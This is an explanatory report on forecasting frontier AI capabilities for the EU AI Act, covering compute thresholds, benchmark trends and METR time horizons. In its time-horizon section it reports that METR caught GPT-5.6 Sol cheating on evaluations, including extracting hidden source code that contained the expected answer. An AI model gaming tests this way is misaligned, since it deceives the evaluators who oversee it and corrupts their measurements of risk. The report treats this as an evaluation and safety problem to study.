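A provider can tell when its own model will pass 10^25 FLOP without using these trends, because it decides how many chips to use and for how long. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period in Article 52(1) of the AI Act starts then. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute for as long as the model is in use.

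Besides pre-training, the total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples that the developer discarded. If a developer merges several models, their training compute counts as well. The total excludes compute for safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one. A hypothetical company that plans a pre-training run of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and reserves 20% of its total compute for post-training would have a total of 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would have to notify. Erben and colleagues report a post-training share of about 20% for DeepSeek's R1.

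The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. Providers can use any method they judge accurate to within 30%, but they must document their assumptions. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the actual figure could therefore be 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines contain no rule for such a case. However, a provider may have to notify as soon as crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely" according to the guidelines, so a provider this close would be wise to notify.

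Erben and colleagues think that a developer is usually certain one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. They recommend a first notification when the company settles its compute allocation, and fuller ones after training and when the model is final. They point out that the first notification gives little information about risk because the model does not exist yet.

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category despite its compute. A capability forecast can have a direct legal effect here, because the European Commission wants to see actual or forecast benchmark results, "for example based on scaling analyses". The provider bears the burden of proof, and planned safeguards do not count in its favour. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument and the trained model then performs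 much better than forecast, the provider must notify again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

### From compute to capability

It is much harder to predict what a given amount of compute will enable a model to do. The evidence linking compute to performance is strongest for pre-training. In Epoch AI data on 231 language models, presented by Erben and colleagues, models from larger training runs were clearly better at predicting the next word of a text. Compute is weakly linked to average scores across many benchmarks, and its link to performance on any single task is unreliable. Risk tiers depend on specific abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or troubleshooting work with a virus, and compute is least informative about these.

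Newer flagship models usually take more compute to train, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known exception. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than their predecessors, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI had instead focused on post-training, where reinforcement learning produced large gains for relatively little compute. A forecaster who measured capability by training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker than GPT-4.5.

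The comparison applies only to the final training run. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI thinks the total used to develop GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Total development compute may therefore be a better guide to progress than the compute used in the final training run, but the legal threshold excludes much of it. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so outsiders can now try to check that prediction.

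Compute also improves a model's results after training. A reasoning model works through a problem in many intermediate steps, and it often does better when its operator allows more steps. This inference compute does not count towards the 10^25 threshold. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's composite index of benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A provider that forecast its next tier in 2024 from training compute alone would have missed most of that acceleration.

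Compute forecasts are still useful. A developer with very little compute cannot build a frontier model by ordinary training, and a planned run ten times larger than the last is a good reason to schedule tests and security work early. Erben and colleagues consider compute the best proxy available before release and recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but not to track specific capabilities.

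### The number of models above 10^25 FLOP

That recommendation runs into a problem, because the number of models added above any fixed threshold rises each year. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), estimate how much computing power will be available for AI and divide the share used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They predict that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval), and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26.

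The forecast's data end before GPT-5, so it may be too high if developers continue to favour post-training over very large runs. There is little doubt that more models will cross the threshold, though. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to do so within months.

The Commission must keep the threshold current and can do so by delegated act, without reopening the AI Act, though Parliament and the member states can object. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts have also supported a revision. The review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal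 note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In late July 2026, the European Commission's consolidated text still set the threshold at 10^25.

Erben and colleagues propose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, this would roughly halve the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2028, but even the low estimate of 45 is more than twice the 20 that Erben and colleagues want to capture. At 5x growth a year, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 17 months, so a one-off increase would soon be out of date. Erben and colleagues' alternative is a threshold that moves with the frontier, for example a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. With Grok 4 as the reference, that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP today.

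Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which is close to the largest runs of that year. Raising the threshold would then exempt models from the Act's strictest duties even though they can do what alarmed regulators three years earlier, unless the Commission designated them individually. A provider whose next model falls between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP cannot yet know whether the duties will apply to that model in 2028, so it would be unwise to cancel its safety work in the hope that they won't.

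## Forecasting benchmark scores

Training compute is a weak predictor of specific abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities, so forecasters often extrapolate benchmark scores directly. They have to account for the fact that scores cannot exceed 100%.

### From scores to odds

Suppose the best model scored 20% on a benchmark in January 2025 and 50% in January 2026. A straight line through these two points rises 30 percentage points a year. It gives a plausible 80% for January 2027 but an impossible 110% for January 2028.

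The usual remedy is to extrapolate the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the score, because odds can grow without limit. A score of 20% means odds of 1/4, and 50% means odds of 1. In the example, the odds quadrupled in a year, and the table shows what happens if they keep quadrupling every year.

| January | Odds | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1/16 | 6% | −10% |
| 2025 | 1/4 | 20% | 20% |
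| 2026 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2027 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 2028 | 16 | 94% | 110% |
| 2029 | 64 | 98% | 140% |

Analysts usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. In the example, the log-odds rise by 1.39 every year, so they form a straight line that ordinary methods can fit. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a log-odds value x back into a score. Over time, these scores follow an S-shaped curve that rises slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

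Because the odds grow exponentially, the doubling-time formula applies to them. Here they double every six months. A score of 90% means odds of 9, which is 3.17 doublings from odds of 1, so the best model would reach 90% about 19 months after January 2026.

The method is least reliable near the ends of the scale. On a test with 50 questions, the odds for three correct answers are about 1.5 times the odds for two. If the odds double every six months, the extra correct answer shifts the forecast by nearly four months. The S-curve also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If some answer keys are wrong, the real ceiling is lower, and the curve will eventually predict scores higher than a model could get by answering every question correctly.

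### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is of little use for forecasting once every new model scores near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by placing models and benchmarks on one scale with no upper limit. It combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses a method similar to one that examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B show which model is stronger, which helps to show whether A or C is harder. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper, but Epoch AI owns the index and has published the code.

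Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores, without using release dates or compute. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

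Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML (machine-learning tasks on unusual data) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), have the same difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gain 14 points a year, that takes them two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. A provider that tests its models twice a year would get only about two useful readings from a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI.

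### How fast the index is rising

Epoch AI found that the top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It describes this as a 90% acceleration that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The 14 points a year quoted earlier come from a later Epoch AI analysis, which fits a line through the 13 models that have set a record since September 2024.

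A forecast made just before the acceleration would have predicted a top score of 150 about a year and a half too late. GPT-4 Turbo had the top score in April 2024, at 127.6. At 8 points a year, the top score would have reached 150 in early 2027, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025.

The exact month of the change is uncertain. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its method looks for a single sudden break, while real accelerations may be more gradual. Epoch AI also notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

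Extending the line to 12 November 2026 gives an ECI of 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model. That interval spans about eight months of progress at the current pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, at the upper edge of the interval. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI had changed its statistical method a week earlier. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the change was meant to produce better-justified uncertainty estimates.

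A steady rise in the index does not mean that ability grows in equal steps. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. The modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, so "14 points a year" describes performance on these benchmarks and does not directly measure what a model can do in the world.

A single overall score can also hide differences between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra's scores as 166 overall, 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software, at 167. A provider analysing cyber offence should probably give more weight to the software score, although ordinary programming tests do not measure hacking directly.

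### Saturation, harnesses and faulty tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a benchmark can saturate. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The odds of a correct answer had doubled more than nine times, or about once every six weeks. If they had doubled every six months, the same increase would have taken almost five years.

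A forecaster in July 2025 had very little evidence, since 5% of the original 50 problems is two or three correct answers. In June 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, after Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the rise may come from the corrections. The ECI record rose by only 16 points between GPT-5 and Astra, which was close to its trend, so a jump on one benchmark need not mean that progress in general has sped up.

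The result also depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for Astra on the same day. On this set of interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The gap is more than nine doublings of the odds, although this close to 100%, small changes in the score cause large changes in the odds.

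A trend line should use one harness throughout, because otherwise a change of harness will look like a sudden improvement in the models. For a safety decision, however, the score from the best available harness is usually the better guide, because a determined user can also improve the harness. A provider should probably keep two series, one with a fixed harness to measure the pace of progress and one with the best available harness to measure what its models can currently do.

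Faulty tasks can remain in a benchmark even after careful checking. Human reviewers had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, and in September Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

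The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, at least 82 of which are faulty. A model that solved every sound task and failed the faulty ones would score about 84%. Models that have memorized the expected fixes can score higher, but that would not show that they are better at programming.

### Testing six ways to forecast scores

Few researchers have checked score forecasts against later results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods. Two use an S-curve to predict a benchmark score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability from compute or release date, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score.

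One of the general measures is Elo, a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The other is PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models.

For the backtest, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. The table shows the root mean square error for the best models in percentage points, which measures the typical error but gives extra weight to large misses.

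| Path to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date worked better than compute in both two-step comparisons, perhaps because it also reflects better algorithms. The path through PC-1 was the most accurate, but few leading models had scores on all the necessary benchmarks, so Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their actual forecasts.

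They forecast three benchmarks of multi-step tasks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where a score of 1 matches human experts). For the first two, they made separate forecasts for a simple harness and for the best public ones. The harness mattered a lot even in 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

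| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% simple, 87% best | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% simple, 66% best | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best harness. With the simple harness, the forecast date for a 90% score moved to January 2028 on SWE-bench Verified and June 2027 on Cybench.

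The forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for the start of 2026 was about six points too high. The leading result at that time was the 80.9% that Anthropic had announced for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Errors of this size were normal in the backtest. The faulty tasks may explain part of the gap, since the S-curve assumed that a model could reach 100%. The forecast that models would reach 90% in March is no longer a fair test, because OpenAI's audit had already shown that high scores on this benchmark meant little.

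The forecast for Cybench was too low. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a success rate of 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the best-harness forecast for a few months later was 66%. Anthropic gave the model ten attempts at each task, which accounts for some of the difference. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because most of their data came from models that predated the shift to reasoning and longer thinking time.

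For a provider, the error on the hacking test is more serious because it would make safeguards late. The backtest could hardly have revealed this error, because some of its test periods were only two months long and it used question-and-answer benchmarks instead of multi-step tasks. An error of 8 to 10 points over a few months is not a reliable guide to the error a year ahead.

### What a score shows about danger

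A general benchmark score indicates how capable a model is, but dangerous models do not always have the highest scores. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models*, argues that a model below the frontier on general tests might still help someone carry out a cyberattack. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published the study, but it does not represent the Commission's position. The study refers to the third draft of the Code.

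Vanschoren proposes that regulators consider both general capability and results on safety benchmarks when they decide which models carry systemic risk. To limit costs, every model would first undergo cheap tests, mainly of general capability. Only models that exceed a set threshold, show warning signs or are meant for high-risk uses would then undergo expensive tests for specific dangers. He also recommends updating the benchmarks about every six months.

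The Code requires every provider to examine four risks, and such tests can contribute more to forecasts for some of them than for others. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature, while tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. For loss of control, he cites METR's time horizon, which is not a percentage score. One survey lists 144 safety datasets, but many are narrow, and many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

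Some safety benchmarks measure ability, such as whether a model can exploit a software flaw, while others measure willingness, such as how often it refuses a harmful request. Ability has tended to rise as models improve, so an S-curve is a reasonable starting point for forecasting it. Willingness depends largely on how the developer trains the model, and it can change abruptly in either direction between versions. A provider should therefore not extrapolate a falling rate of harmful answers to conclude that its next model will be safer. Attackers may also find a way around the refusals.

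DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes, contains both kinds of measurement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI developed it with a US government centre and tested about 30 leading models. The models typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use.

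A forecaster could reasonably extrapolate the 67% once there are a few years of results, but even a score of 100% would not prove that a beginner could make a chemical weapon. Making one also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which a written test does not measure. A low score is more informative if the evaluators used a strong harness and several attempts, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much help with the chemistry they cover.

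## Forecasting task time horizons

METR's time horizons express a model's ability in hours of skilled human work, whereas a score of 67% on a chemistry test gives a risk analyst little idea of how much work the model can do. Analysts can extrapolate time horizons with a doubling time, but measuring them takes several steps, and each step adds uncertainty to the forecast.

### From timed tasks to a trend

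In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 automatically scored tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People need three seconds to pick the shell script out of four file names, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to rewrite a trading simulator to run 30 times faster. The longest tasks take them about 30 hours.

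METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. METR had no human times for 21 of the original tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

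p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the model's results, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks so that no family dominates.

The same formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

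t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% success, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table shows an invented model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1.

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes.

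To get a trend, METR takes the models that were at the frontier when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

log2(horizon) = a + b × release date

If b is the number of doublings per year, the doubling time is 12/b months. Suppose the best models of January 2024, 2025 and 2026 had horizons of 15 minutes, 40 minutes and four hours. The line of best fit rises by two doublings a year, so the doubling time is six months, and the line gives a horizon of 14 hours for January 2027. Doubling the 2026 horizon twice would give 16 hours, because that horizon is slightly above the line.

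### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It had grown from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its reasoning model o3, released in April 2025. They trusted the slope more than any single value because a sample of tasks that happens to suit AI lengthens every model's horizon but, as with compute estimates, doesn't change the slope.

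Extending the trend in task time horizons to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, gave a date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval covered noise from the tasks, the runs and the choice of models. It did not include possible changes in the trend or doubts about whether the results carry over to real work, which together made up most of the uncertainty in the forecast.

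In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR published doubling times for three periods, and the table applies each to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours.

| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Reaches 167 hours |
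|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x | January 2027 |

The forecast dates are 13 months apart, although every row uses the same measurements. If a provider defines a risk tier by a time horizon, the forecast date for reaching that tier has the same spread.

A trend fitted to a long period includes the early years, when growth was slower. If growth has since sped up, the trend with a 196-day doubling time is out of date and will predict that models reach a given time horizon later than they actually do. A trend fitted to a shorter period reflects a change sooner but is based on few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 and put little confidence in a trend from those years alone. The January update gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since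 2023 and none for the doubling time since 2024.

Changing the tasks can also change the slope. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. Horizons on the new suite were 35% and 57% lower for two GPT-4 versions and 55% higher for GPT-5. These shifts at the start and end of the period made the line steeper, although the models were the same.

### The March 2026 correction

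On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, a penalty on steep curves that had made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

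Cutting a time horizon estimate by 20% moves a forecast date by about a third of a doubling time, or six weeks with a doubling time of 131 days. The trend barely changed. Poleg charts METR's results file with newer models included, and gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

The same analysis examined other choices that METR could reasonably have made. For Opus 4.6, they make more difference than the error did.

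| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Without Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very easy tasks, its 50% horizon falls to nine hours, even though extra successes would be expected to lengthen it. The formula can only fit such failures by flattening the whole curve, so without them the curve is steeper and reaches 50% sooner. The 80% horizon lengthens instead, almost doubling to over two hours.

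The adjustment for noise corrects a different bias, which comes from errors in estimating task length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, so a model that solves them gets too much credit.

METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Its alternative calculations mostly stayed within that range but also mostly lowered the recent 50% values, so 12 hours is probably a high estimate. If the true figure were half that, forecast dates would be about four months later at the rate of growth since 2023.

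### The ceiling at 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By February 2026, METR (2026) was describing the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of its 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or more.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major advance after Opus 4.6, to its chart. METR could estimate only that the model's 50% horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The page that hosts the chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has since carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

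The next attempt was harder to interpret because the time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard ReAct agent harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

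| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | Not given |

The range from 11.3 to 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or 19 months of progress at the pace since 2023. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks most informative to METR, which is why the upper limit of that interval exceeds five working years.

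METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend. That seems reasonable, because if the trend since 2023 had continued from Opus 4.6, it would have reached about 25 hours by late June, which is inside the first interval. But Sol can't serve as evidence that the trend held, because METR used the trend to interpret Sol's results. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

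A provider that measures horizons itself will face the same scoring problem. Counting cheating as failure is right if the aim is to measure whether the model can do the work. The cheating still belongs in the risk analysis, because a model that breaks the test's rules to find hidden answers shows skills relevant to cyber offence and loss of control.

### Updates in November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially,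 but models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. METR staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Two weeks earlier, METR had reported on progress inside Anthropic after spending eleven weeks reviewing internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's central finding that progress on well-defined tasks was nearly twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that figure very uncertain.

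If other developers speed up in the same way, doubling times fitted to models from 2023 to 2025 will be too long. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of what METR thought best supported its conclusions, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also saw no sign of a major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that.

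### Checking the March 2025 trend against 2026

The 207-day trend is now old enough to backtest. The calculation starts from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which has a 60-minute horizon on the January 2026 suite. Using the new suite's value avoids mistaking a change of tasks for progress. The table also includes the faster 143-day rate that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models.

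| Model | Release | Forecast at 207 days | Forecast at 143 days | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 h | 2.2 h | 3.6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 h | 3.8 h | 5.3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 h | 5.4 h | 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.9 h | 7.2 h | at least 16 h |

Both rates gave forecasts that were too low for all four models, and the gap widened. With a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for GPT-5 was about half of the measured horizon, and the forecast for Mythos Preview was at most a quarter. The measured values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the March correction, but reducing them by 20% would not close the gap. Even the lower limit for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is more than twice the forecast.

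The four misses are less independent than they look, because an unusually easy set of long tasks would have raised all the recent horizons together. A more cautious test uses the low figure of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6. The 207-day trend reaches that horizon in October 2026, eight months after the model's release. With the published value of 12 hours, the forecast is 13 months late.

A provider that had planned a safeguard around a 12-hour horizon would therefore have expected to need it in March 2027 but would have needed it in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had already noted that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend line and that growth might have sped up.

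Other forecasters also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a best 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Her forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative a month after she made them. A related measure covers tasks that a model solves without writing out its reasoning. Its researchers had made a median forecast that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra in September 2026, though the model nearly saturated the test.

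*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits the trend to frontier models from before capable coding agents arrived and compares the result with later models, which is a sound design for a backtest. It follows METR's rule of omitting models with horizons over 16 hours. The rule keeps out unreliable numbers, but it also removes the most capable models, so the trend could look slower than it is. Treating Mythos Preview's horizon as a lower bound, as in the table above, would be fairer.

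### The UK institute's cyber horizons

METR's suite mixes some cybersecurity tasks with ordinary programming tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons only on a narrow set of hacking tasks, and it uses an 80% success rate instead of 50%.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time was eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the February 2026 estimate, for the period since late 2024, was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a new, faster trend.

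A provider that expected to reach its next cyber tier after three doublings would have planned for 24 months in November and 14 months in February. After the two new models, it could not rely on either figure. The provider could sensibly have brought its expected date forward at once and waited for more models before fitting a new trend line, since two are too few to estimate a slope reliably.

The shorter doubling time is close to the one for general software tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites a doubling time of about 4.2 months for METR's software horizons since late 2024. It also reports AISI's tests on cyber ranges, simulated company networks where a model must carry out a whole intrusion after gaining initial access. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. In three of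 ten attempts, Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before.

The range results help to show that the jump in horizons was not just a quirk of the narrow tasks, because the ranges test whether a model can complete the steps in sequence. Three or six successes out of ten are well below the 80% success rate that AISI uses for its horizons, but an attacker who can make several attempts may not need 80%.

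### Objections and METR's replies

Critics of METR's task selection first point to the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for the best models in 2025. Because the topics of the tasks are public, a developer could improve its result by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One of the METR paper's authors, replying to another critique, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, conceded that a time horizon makes poor use of data and that the team had created roughly the fewest tasks that gave acceptable error bars.

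METR keeps most of its tasks private to guard against models being trained on them. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of that drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's explanation is that the model is very good at this type of task. Even if that is right, a handful of tasks accounts for almost five hours of the model's 12-hour horizon.

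In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared this with how long the tasks take people. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A rise in time horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Their statistical models, which allow for this, predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did.

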